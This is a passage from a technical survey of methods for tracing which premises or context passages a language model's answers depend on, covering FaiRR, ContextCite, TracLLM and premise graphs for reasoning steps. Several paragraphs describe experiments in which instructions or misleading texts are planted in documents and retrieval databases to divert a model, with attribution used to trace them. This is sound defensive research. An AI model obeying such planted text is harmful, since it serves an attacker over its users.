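Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, showed that this gap can matter. They took theories with unfamiliar names on which ProofWriter had made mistakes, cut them down to the essential sentences, and then put the others back one at a time. From "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", ProofWriter concluded that Chris is quiet and cited both sentences. When the researchers added "Steve is blue", it concluded that Dave is quiet, although the theory mentioned no one called Dave, and it cited the same two sentences. The added sentence changed the conclusion, so the citation omits something the step relied on. Because the researchers chose theories on which the model had failed, the example can't tell us how often this happens. Citations may be more accurate for the steps that the model gets right.

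The iterative version also takes a lot of computation, because it derives everything it can before looking for the statement it was asked about. Theories in the deepest dataset have 9.8 conclusions on average and as many as 21, so a typical theory takes about 11 runs, but the same runs can be used for every question about it. Each new conclusion lengthens the input, which has a default limit of 512 tokens. Tafjord and colleagues suggest guiding the search towards the question.

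### Making the answer pass through the chosen premises

One way to close the gap within a step is to choose the premises first and hide everything else from the model that draws the conclusion. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) did this with a general-purpose language model and five worked examples in the prompt. The model receives the theory and the question and scores every sentence, and a program takes the sentence with the highest score. The program repeats this until it has enough sentences for one inference. In a second call, the model receives only those sentences, without the question, and writes what follows from them. The program adds this conclusion to the theory, and after a fixed number of rounds the last conclusion becomes the answer.

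Creswell and colleagues restricted the selector to scoring because it often made up facts when allowed to write its own selection. A successor, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), also lets the selector pick only statements from the given text.

A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% on ten reasoning tasks with this method, 41.32% when it wrote out its reasoning in one go, and 2.94% when it answered directly. The last score is so low largely because answers had to match the expected text exactly. When the model could choose from a list of answers, it scored 57.31% without any selection step, although guessing also scores higher in that format. The gain over direct answering is therefore hard to judge, and the record the method leaves is a stronger argument for using it.

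FaiRR, proposed by Sanyal and colleagues, divides the work among three trained modules. The first picks a rule, the second picks facts to go with that rule, and the third writes the conclusion from only the chosen rule and facts. On ordinary puzzles, FaiRR produced slightly fewer exact proofs than the iterative ProofWriter (98.8% against 99.7%). It produced more on puzzles with unfamiliar names (95.9% against 88.4%), but again slightly fewer on those with unfamiliar attributes. It also ran 3.5 times as fast, because it takes the question into account when choosing rules.

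Creswell and colleagues call the resulting record "causal". The design guarantees that an unselected sentence can affect a conclusion only by affecting the selection, but the conclusion may still not depend on the selected sentences. For example, the always-green model would conclude "Bob is green" from any sentence about Bob. Hiding the question makes such behaviour less likely, but ruling it out would require swapping the selected sentences for others and checking that the conclusion changes.

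The selector's choices also remain unexplained. It receives the full theory and the question, so a superficial cue for the answer "green" could lead it to pick sentences that produce that answer. The proof would be valid but would not show the cue. FaiRR's decision to stop is unexplained too. In a sample of 50 of its errors, 80% came from stopping too early, which can leave a provable statement labelled "unknown". FaiRR gives no premises for that label, which depends on a module that received the whole theory.

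### Premises added, left out and invented

Under metrics such as exact match, a list with one extra sentence gets the same score as a useless list. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, counted each kind of error separately. They used syllogisms, arguments built from statements such as "All a are b" and "Some a are not b", with made-up words in place of the letters. Each theory had about 40 premises, from which about 1,300 conclusions followed. They constructed the theories so that every conclusion had exactly one minimal sufficient set of premises, and therefore one correct list.

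They trained a small T5 and GPT-4o-mini to output that set. Some versions trained on chains of "all" statements of every length, while others trained without the shortest or the longest chains. The table shows the percentage of lists that were exactly right.

| Test questions | T5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths | 94 | 94 |
| Shortest chains, included in training | 99 | 98 |
| Shortest chains, left out of training | 84 | 76 |
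| Longest chains, included in training | 79 | 83 |
| Longest chains, left out of training | 80 | 82 |

Leaving out the shortest chains made a difference, but leaving out the longest made almost none. So a model that can list the premises for a long argument may fail on a short argument of the same form, which would be surprising if it had learned what each premise contributes.

Some of these failures were lists that contained all the necessary premises and about five unnecessary ones. Accepting such lists would raise GPT-4o-mini's score on the unfamiliar short chains by 9 points and T5's by 2. These lists are sufficient sets, so a reader can still use them to verify the conclusion.

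The remaining errors were more serious. Depending on the model and the training, 65% to 82% of these wrong lists included premises that weren't in the theory. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues think the models confuse one form of argument with another. For example, "Some b are c" may follow from two chains that start at the same term, but the model uses a form of argument that needs a "some" premise and makes one up when the theory has none. PROVER and FaiRR can't make up premises, because they label the sentences they receive instead of writing new ones.

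An unreliable list can still be useful if something else checks it. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues passed the predicted premises to a simple theorem prover, which fell back on the full theory if it found no proof. The average number of steps per proof fell from about 500,000 to about 250 with the best-trained models. A wrong list can slow the prover down but cannot make it produce a wrong proof. This use doesn't require the list to reflect anything the neural model relied on.

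### Results for more recent models

Large language models can now attempt these tasks without special training. Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, gave models a theorem and a pool of statements and asked for the smallest subset that proves the theorem. They produced the reference answers by pruning a sufficient set with a theorem prover, much like the deletion algorithm. The pruned set may not be the smallest, so a model could in principle lose marks for finding a smaller one.

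At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 93% on the easiest problems and 44% on the hardest, averaged over this task and two others. More reasoning may help a lot. At its high setting, GPT-5 recovered all 18 links between the shuffled statements of one topology proof, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 each missed some.

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, used real collections of definitions from medicine, food and biology. They gave models a conclusion and a set of statements, and asked them to extract the statements behind the conclusion. The set also included irrelevant statements, which belong to no minimal sufficient set for the conclusion. Some models, including o4-mini and Qwen3-32B, did well overall but struggled when the conclusion needed more than a simple chain of reasoning. Large amounts of irrelevant material lowered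 performance by up to 47%, and missing premises lowered it by up to 38%. Stronger models may be less affected by irrelevant statements. *QMFOL* (2026) reports that 20 distracting statements reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 less than that of most other models, although it tested only the models' answers.

Selecting the relevant premises of a short syllogism is close to solved. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a public competition that included this task. In one entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model alone reached an F1 of 98.9%, and a version that translated the text into a fixed form and applied explicit rules reached 95.4%. The rule-based version differed from the gold list on 16 of 190 items, largely because premises overlapped. In one case it left out a general statement that the conclusion did not strictly need, so at least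 some of the remaining errors may come from redundancy in the problems.

All of these results measure agreement with gold premises, not what the models' own answers depended on.

### What a proof checker settles

With a proof checker, readers don't have to trust the model's own list of premises. The best known, Lean, is a language for writing proofs that a small program verifies step by step. It can print every axiom a finished proof depends on, including those used only to prove earlier results (lemmas) that the proof cites. If someone entered the five sentences about Bob and Dave as axioms and proved "Bob is green" in the obvious way, Lean would list only the three about Bob.

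*Reap* (2026) describes a small model that suggests lemmas for the next step of a proof. Its training data come from references in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and contain about 900,000 distinct pairs, each containing an unfinished proof and a lemma used there. The data include a lemma only if its name appears in the text of the step, so they omit lemmas that Lean's automation found. Even an exact list of dependences therefore requires deciding what counts as using a lemma.

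Predicting the required premises before a proof exists is much harder. *DAPS* (2026) reports a system whose top 16 predictions include 66% to 79% of the required premises for Mathlib theorems. For competition-style problems, they include only 14%, compared with 2% for the best earlier system. A predicted lemma that would have worked in a different proof presumably counts as a miss.

A checked list of premises is always sufficient, but it may include premises that aren't needed. In the theory where Bob is both big and heavy, a clumsy proof could establish "Bob is rough" in two ways, and Lean would list the premises used in both. Accepted proofs can contain much unnecessary material. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a model that shortened Lean proofs of one set of problems by 87% on average, though a shorter proof does not necessarily use fewer premises. Testing whether a premise is needed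 requires removing it and searching for another proof. If the search runs out of time, the question stays open, and no program can settle every such question in mathematics.

The guarantee also covers only answers that come with an accepted proof. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Gemini 3.1 wrote valid proofs for 6 of 50 hard logic problems and GPT-5.2 for 3. Newer models have since replaced both.

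A checked proof also doesn't explain why a model gave its answer. Lean would accept a correct proof from the always-green model, although none of the premises influenced its answer. A developer can make the output depend on the premises by building a system that releases an answer only when Lean accepts a proof of it from the theory. If someone then deletes "Rough people are green", the network inside the system would still answer "green", but the system can't output that answer because no valid proof remains.

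## Which passages a generated answer drew on, and what the model already knew

RuleTaker outputs one label per question, so deleting a sentence from its input either flips the answer or doesn't. Paragraph-length answers are harder to compare, because almost any change to the input will alter the wording somewhere. Researchers therefore keep the original response fixed and measure how probable it remains when they change the input.

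Context attribution scores each part of the supplied text, called the context, by its effect on the response the model generated. These parts, or sources, are usually sentences or passages. Let $p(R \mid C, Q)$ be the probability the model assigns to the whole response $R$, given the context $C$ and the question $Q$. To test a sentence, one removes it from $C$, feeds in the same response and recomputes this probability. To explain one statement in a longer response, one keeps the earlier part of the response in place and recomputes only that statement's probability.

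Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish context attribution from finding text that supports a statement. If a model misreads a sentence in its context and writes something false, context attribution should still point to that sentence, even though nothing in the context supports the statement.

### ContextCite

Leave-one-out removal works here too, with a drop in log-probability in place of a flip, but it needs one run per source and misses redundant sources. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, removes about half of the sentences at a time:

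1. For each sentence in the context, toss a fair coin to decide whether to keep it.
2. Run the model on the sentences that remain and compute the probability $p$ of the original response.
3. Convert this probability to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Repeat these steps with new coin tosses, at least 32 times in the published tests.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up a weight for each sentence present.
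6. Use the weights as the sentences' scores.

If $v_{ji}$ is 1 when run $j$ includes sentence $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the formula is

$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \approx b + \sum_{i} w_i v_{ji}.$$

The sum of weights predicts log-odds, which can take any value, because a sum used to predict a probability could easily exceed 1. The fit uses LASSO, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$. This penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

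The penalty is reasonable only if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by removing sentences one at a time, and found that usually only a handful changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In that case, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs gave accurate predictions for a context of 98 sentences.

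In another example, Llama-3-70B was asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It named Steven Wilson and his album *Grace for Drowning*. ContextCite gave a weight of 7.96 to the sentence with the album's release date, 5.17 to one that lists King Crimson among the artists Wilson has worked with, and 4.88 to one that identifies the album as his. According to the fitted formula, removing the King Crimson sentence divides the odds of the response by about 176. A sentence about the album's Grammy nomination had the fourth-highest weight, 2.93, although the answer does not logically depend on it.

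ContextCite also assumes that the effects of sentences add up. In the theory where Bob is both big and heavy, the log-odds of the response "Bob is green" might be 4 (a probability of about 98%) whenever the remaining sentences prove it and −4 (about 2%) otherwise. With unlimited runs and no penalty, the best weights would then be 3.5 for "Rough people are green", 1.5 for each of the four sentences that belong to only one proof, and 0 for the two sentences about Dave and young people, with a constant $b$ of −7.

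| Sentences removed | Predicted log-odds | Actual log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4 |
| "Bob is big" | 1 | 4 |
| "Bob is big" and "Big people are rough" | −0.5 | 4 |
| "Bob is big" and "Bob is heavy" | −0.5 | −4 |
| "Rough people are green" | −1 | −4 |

These weights are more informative than a leave-one-out list, which contains only the shared rule. "Bob is big" gets some credit because the proof that uses Bob's weight is already broken in many of the random runs. But the formula makes the same prediction for a removal that leaves one proof intact as for a removal that breaks both. No other choice of weights would get every such pair right.

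Credit also shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. If two sentences each suffice for the response, each one matters only in the half of the runs that leave out the other. If five do, each matters in only one run in 16. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest keeping a few runs out of the fit to check its predictions.

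Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tests models on long documents in which a fact may appear on several pages. Masking the location that annotators had marked often left the answer correct. In every test, more than 22% of the originally correct answers stayed correct under that mask but became wrong when the mask also covered the other copies of the fact.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out removal and with scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. They tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives in every comparison. Attention-based scores came close for Llama but did badly for Phi. ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the response, but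 the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the response.

The researchers also planted instructions in articles to divert the model from its task. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. In one apparent failure, the model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to the article's own sentence about a Vietnam War protester who burned himself to death, not to the planted text. But the model also refused when the planted text was absent, so the attribution was probably right and should not have been counted as an error.

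Removing a sentence can also change what the others mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Two scores for attributions

Most documents have no theorem prover to supply correct answers, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues test attributions by further removals. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures the effect of removing $T_k$, the $k$ sources with the highest scores:

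$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q).$$

A larger drop is better. This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, with the length of the list fixed.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates the scores of all the sources together. One draws a new set of random removals and, for each, adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response after each removal. It is 1 if the sums rank the removals in exactly the same order as the probabilities do, and about 0 if the sums don't help predict that order.

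Both scores favour methods that work by removing text. Exact leave-one-out removal achieves the largest possible top-1 drop by definition, and ContextCite fits its weights to almost the same quantity that the LDS measures. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) makes this criticism and reports figures consistent with it. On HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.87, while TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context, had an LDS of 0.12. TokenShapley may be a worse method, but a method that accurately measured something other than the effect of removal would also have a low LDS.

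### Cutting the cost

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates leave-one-out scores for large models with less computation. Transformers read text from left to right, so deleting a sentence doesn't change the intermediate results for the text before it. Storing those results avoids about half of the computation. The method saves more by removing whole paragraphs first, then testing sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

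Using a smaller model of the same family gives the largest saving. The smaller model receives the large model's response and the shortened contexts, and its drops in log-probability replace the large model's. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

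Together these measures can speed up attribution more than 300-fold, making it about 30 times faster than generating the response. Attribution can be faster than generation because a model can score an existing response in one pass but has to write a new one token by token.

Liu and colleagues find that AttriBoT is as accurate as ContextCite and uses far less compute. However, they define accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite doesn't try to reproduce. Like those scores, AttriBoT misses a passage's influence when another passage contains the same information. A small model has also learned fewer facts than the large model it substitutes for, so it may depend on a passage that the large model doesn't need. The overall correlations don't separate out such cases.

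*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches a context of hundreds of passages for the $K$ that contributed most to the answer. It divides the context into at most $2K$ groups, scores each group as a unit, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups and splits each of them in half. It repeats the scoring and splitting until every group is a single passage. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, this takes six rounds of at most ten groups each.

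TracLLM can score each group by its Shapley value, which is the average of what the group contributes when added to different sets of the other groups. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports "Alice is taller than Charlie". Each passage contributes little when it is added before the other, which lowers its average. Wang and colleagues therefore average only the largest 20% or so of each group's contributions.

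They tested the method as a way to investigate attacks. In one test, they inserted the same false instruction at five places in a long document. In the other, they added five misleading texts per question to a database from which the system retrieved 50 passages. For one dataset from each kind of attack, the table shows what share of the passages picked by each method were malicious and how many seconds the method took per case. The "single passage" method gives the model one passage at a time and records the probability of the response.

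| Method | Repeated instruction | Time | Misleading texts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single passage | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out removal does badly because four copies remain after any single deletion. ContextCite has a milder form of the same problem, since only about 16 of its 500 random runs will exclude all five copies. Each malicious text is enough by itself, so the single-passage method does about as well as TracLLM, and it takes a hundredth of the time. It would fail on the passages about Alice, Bob and Charlie, but these two tests contain few cases like that, so they give little evidence for TracLLM's main advantage.

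Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds the responsible passages when the response requires all of them together and when any one of them is enough. The theory in which Bob is both big and heavy fits neither case, because it has two separate proofs of three sentences each.

### Influence through the model's own words

A statement in a long response can also be hard to attribute if it depends on an earlier one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Attributing the first statement identifies the passage that gives the year of birth, but attributing the second may not identify any passage, because the first statement stays in place during the test and already supplies the year.

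Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It first uses an existing attribution method to score how much each earlier sentence, in the prompt or the response, directly influences each generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then traces the influence back through the response to the prompt.

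Suppose the first statement draws 0.9 of its influence from the passage with the year of birth and 0.1 from a passage with today's date. The second statement draws 0.7 from the first statement, 0.05 directly from the birth passage and 0.25 directly from the date passage. The birth passage's total influence on the second statement is $0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.68$, and the date passage's is $0.25 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.32$. The birth passage has more total influence, although the date passage has five times as much direct influence. If the matrix $A$ holds all the direct influences, $A(I-A)^{-1}$ gives all the totals, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

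Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and five underlying attribution methods. On arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured the share of necessary sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE improved this share in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. When they removed prompt sentences in order of score, the probability of the original output also fell faster with CAGE's rankings than with rankings based on direct influence alone. They did not compare CAGE with ContextCite.

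Walker and Ewetz accept two drawbacks of the design. Setting negative scores to zero discards any sentence that made the output less likely, and adding influence along paths treats the model as linear. CAGE can also divide credit among parts of the prompt but can't show that none of them mattered, a limitation they don't discuss. Since the influences on each sentence add up to 1 and every path ends in the prompt, the prompt's total credit is always 1, even for a statement that the model would have written with no documents.

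Attribution can also mislead when it counts the model's own earlier words among the possible causes. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes someone who investigates a false claim in a summary, finds that most of the credit goes to the words just before it, and concludes that the source document was not to blame. But those scores show what helped to predict the next word. Finding which part of the document led to the claim requires holding the generated words fixed and dividing the credit among the document's sentences only. In a test on 120 questions with one model, the words already generated received 29% of the credit for the next word and the question received 25%.

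### The premise that is not in the text

A response can depend on knowledge that the model learned in training and stores in its weights. Everything so far has assumed that it depends only on the input. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models asked for the capital of France answer "Paris" whether the accompanying document states that fact or only mentions that snow melted on the hills. The model must have used its own knowledge in the second case, but in the first it could have used either source.

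In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a user asks about version 1 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data, and the context includes documentation stating that `df.append()` works in that version. This passage supports the model's answer, but if the model learned the same fact in training, removing the passage hardly lowers the probability of the answer. The passage then gets a score near zero, the same as an irrelevant passage.

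This is the redundancy problem again, because two sets of facts are each sufficient for the answer. An experimenter can delete a fact such as "Bob is heavy" from a theory, but here one of the sets is stored in the model's weights, and the experimenter can't delete it from there.

### Passages of known origin

To study the effect, Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew by training them further on selected texts. They gave each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity a context of six segments, three from those texts and three from texts left out of the further training. GPT-4o joined the six segments into one readable document, with a record of where each came from.

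Each model then had a base version and a version fine-tuned on the first group of texts. When no context was given, fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

The first measurements use only the base version, for which the context is the main source of new information. Let $A_{\text{none}}$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ be its accuracy with no context and with all six segments, $A_{\text{top}}$ its accuracy with only the $k$ highest-scoring segments, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ its accuracy without those $k$. Then

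$$\text{top-}k\text{ utility} = \frac{A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 40% without the context, 80% with all of it, 70% with only the chosen segments, and 60% with those segments removed. The chosen segments alone recover 30 of the 40 points that the context adds, so utility is 0.75. Removing them lowers accuracy by 20 points, half of what the context adds, so removal impact is 0.5. Utility and removal impact are counterparts of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they are based on correct answers instead of probabilities. Higher is better for both utility and removal impact.

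The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. The last column compares how each method ranks the segments on the base model and on the fine-tuned one, with most weight on the top places. Identical rankings score 1.

| Method | Utility, top 1 | Removal impact, top 1 | Utility, top 3 | Removal impact, top 3 | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
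| TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The three segments TracLLM ranks highest provide the whole benefit of the context, yet removing them loses less than half of it, so the other three segments must provide much of the same benefit. TracLLM picks the most useful segments, but its ranking also changes the most after fine-tuning. Across all three models, agreement between rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56.

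Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the scores could separate the two groups of segments in the fine-tuned models. For each method, they added a rule that treats a high score as a sign that the model needed the segment, and a low score as a sign that it already knew the contents. The best result, from TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, was 52% of segments labeled correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

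The methods had almost no chance of doing well on this test, because it included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly with no context and the base model did not. The fine-tuned model could do without all six segments, so removing any one of them would have had little effect. An irrelevant segment from the unfamiliar texts would also get a low score, and the rule would label it as something the model knew. The result shows that nobody should read a low score as evidence of prior knowledge, but it does not show how well the methods work when the model needs some segments and not others.

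### Is the low score a mistake?

One could object that the pandas passage deserves its score near zero, because the model would have given the same answer without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take this view of ContextCite. They note that low scores for supporting passages may surprise users, and explain that the scores measure what caused the response.

Trinh and colleagues reply that "contribute" can refer to the text of a passage or to the knowledge it carries. Removing the passage tests whether the model would still have given this response without the text. In the second sense, a passage contributes if the knowledge in it helped to produce a correct answer, wherever the model got that knowledge. The fact about `df.append()` contributed in this sense, so its score should be high even if the model learned the fact in training.

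The objection is right about the question that ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM were built to answer. No method that measures the effect of deleting text could satisfy the second reading, because deleting a passage leaves the knowledge in the model. An accurate measure of the first kind should also change its rankings after fine-tuning, since the model no longer depends on some of the segments.

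In practice, though, a system that drops low-scoring passages could still discard the documentation that a programmer needs to check the answer. Trinh and colleagues point out that one recent method, SelfCite, trains models to cite sources using scores of this kind as the reward.

Neither reading covers the question users are perhaps most likely to have, which is whether the model took a given answer from the passage or from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether deleting context can answer this. It reports the chance that a claim of one origin scores higher than a claim of the other, where guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out removal reached 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing the entire context reached 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one model, reached 0.51. A different score, which compares likelihoods token by token, did much better. The explanation offered for the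 poor results is that a model can reproduce the same answer from whichever source remains, so the drop is small whichever one it used. Philosophers' cases of pre-emption, such as the second stone thrown at the bottle, have the same structure.

Running the model without documents can show that it can answer from memory, but not that it used that memory when it had documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which an irrelevant passage, such as one about medieval poetry before a question about a film director, made six models disregard an answer they could give from memory in over 60% of cases. Replacing a fact is sometimes more informative than deleting it. Given a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, and told to follow relevant documents, the models that Afendulev and colleagues tested usually answered "Tokyo". This shows that they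 used the false document, but when a document is true, it agrees with the model's memory, and the answer doesn't show which of the two the model used.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) compares two methods for identifying the knowledge in a model's weights directly. One looks for influential training examples and the other for influential neurons. The methods gave different explanations of the same predictions. Training a model on the examples the first method selected worked no better than training it on the same number of random examples.

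### Answering when the passages do not suffice

A model's memory matters most when the passages lack the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave 12 open-weight models 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages.

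| Model | Answered with insufficient passages | Refused with sufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

The models that least often answered without support also tended to refuse questions they could have answered, so general caution explains part of the difference between models. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. But Majmudar and Filatova saw much the same tendency to answer rather than abstain in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on their linguistic puzzles.

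An answer that the passages don't support may still be right, since the model may have learned it in training. But Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. A passage that names the right people and places apparently makes the model more likely to answer a question it would otherwise have declined. Such a passage may well get a high attribution score because it influenced the answer, even though it doesn't support it.

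Whether the passages suffice to answer the question is a matter of logical dependence, and it can be judged before any model has answered. Chen and colleagues built a small scorer that takes only the question and the passages as input. It ranked a sufficient set above an insufficient one in 83.7% of pairs, averaged over six datasets, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model given the same task. If the passages don't suffice and the model answers anyway, even an accurate list of the passages that influenced the answer can't contain everything the answer needs.

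## Which earlier steps a reasoning step needs

Current models usually write intermediate steps before they answer, so an answer's premises include the model's own earlier conclusions. Suppose a stall sells three boxes of 12 eggs in the morning and two in the afternoon, at 20 cents an egg, and someone asks a model how much money the stall takes. The model writes:

1. In the morning, the stall sold 3 × 12 = 36 eggs.
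2. In the afternoon, it sold 2 × 12 = 24 eggs.
3. In all, it sold 36 + 24 = 60 eggs.
4. At 20 cents each, 60 eggs bring in $12.

Steps 1 and 2 together justify step 3, and step 3 justifies step 4. These are logical dependencies between sentences in the trace. The model relies on a step if removing it would change the final answer, and the pattern of reliance can be quite different from the logical one. If someone deletes step 2 and asks the model for the answer, the model will almost certainly still answer $12, because step 3 contains the number 24.

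### The premises of a single step

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, turn a trace into a graph by linking each step to its premises. The premises $\mathcal{P}_i$ of a step $s_i$ are a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it and from which nothing more can go. If $\mathcal{F}$ is 1 when a step is verifiable and 0 when it is not, then

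$$\mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in \mathcal{P}_i.$$

The earlier steps that a reasoning step needs form a minimal sufficient set for that step, rather than for an answer. For step 4 of the egg problem, this set contains only step 3.

The definition does not specify how much work the verifier may do. A strong verifier could redo the whole calculation from the question and check step 4 without any earlier steps. Mukherjee and colleagues describe $\mathcal{F}$ only as a function that estimates verifiability. In their experiments, they use language models to judge which steps are premises.

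Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of using a model to identify a step's premises. In the first, the model receives the question, the trace so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the second, it receives one earlier step at a time and decides whether that step is a premise. Their formula for the second method collects every earlier step that verifies the new one by itself, so it misses premises that verify a step only together. Neither step 1 nor step 2 alone verifies the total of 60 eggs, so step 3 would have no premises.

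The pairwise method did do worse in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, but apparently for another reason. On correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4o listed too many premises, so its precision fell from 89.4% to 75.3% while its recall rose from 93.7% to 99.0%. The researchers found that models often marked indirect premises, for example marking step 1 as a premise of step 4 when it supports step 4 only through the steps between them. On solutions with deliberately inserted errors, GPT-4o's recall also fell, from 94.7% to 79.4%. This might reflect missed joint premises, though the researchers don't report checking. Asking about each pair also takes more queries, since a trace of ten steps has 45 pairs.

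The next table gives results for the all-at-once method, in per cent. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | GSM8K F1 | MATH precision | MATH recall | MATH F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 69.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 75.7 | 51.0 | 82.4 | 62.9 |

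The gold premises came from another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, so the F1 scores mostly measure agreement between models. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with o1-preview's premises in four, usually because it had listed extra steps. A small Llama model wrote most of the traces, and GPT-4o made the other 190 by inserting errors into correct ones. The traces average about seven steps, so these results don't show how well a current model would annotate a trace with hundreds.

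### Errors inherited from a faulty premise

The links are most useful when a step contains a mistake. Suppose step 1 had given 3 × 12 as 38. Step 3 would then add 38 and 24 to get 62, and step 4 would give $12.40. The arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 is correct, but both depend on the wrong number from step 1. Mukherjee and colleagues call the mistake in step 1 a native error and the resulting mistakes in steps 3 and 4 accumulation errors. Step 2 is still correct, but earlier work would generally have discarded it along with everything else after the first error.

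Their procedure finds both kinds of error:

1. A model checks the arithmetic of each step in isolation.
2. It checks whether the step follows from its premises, without access to the rest of the trace.
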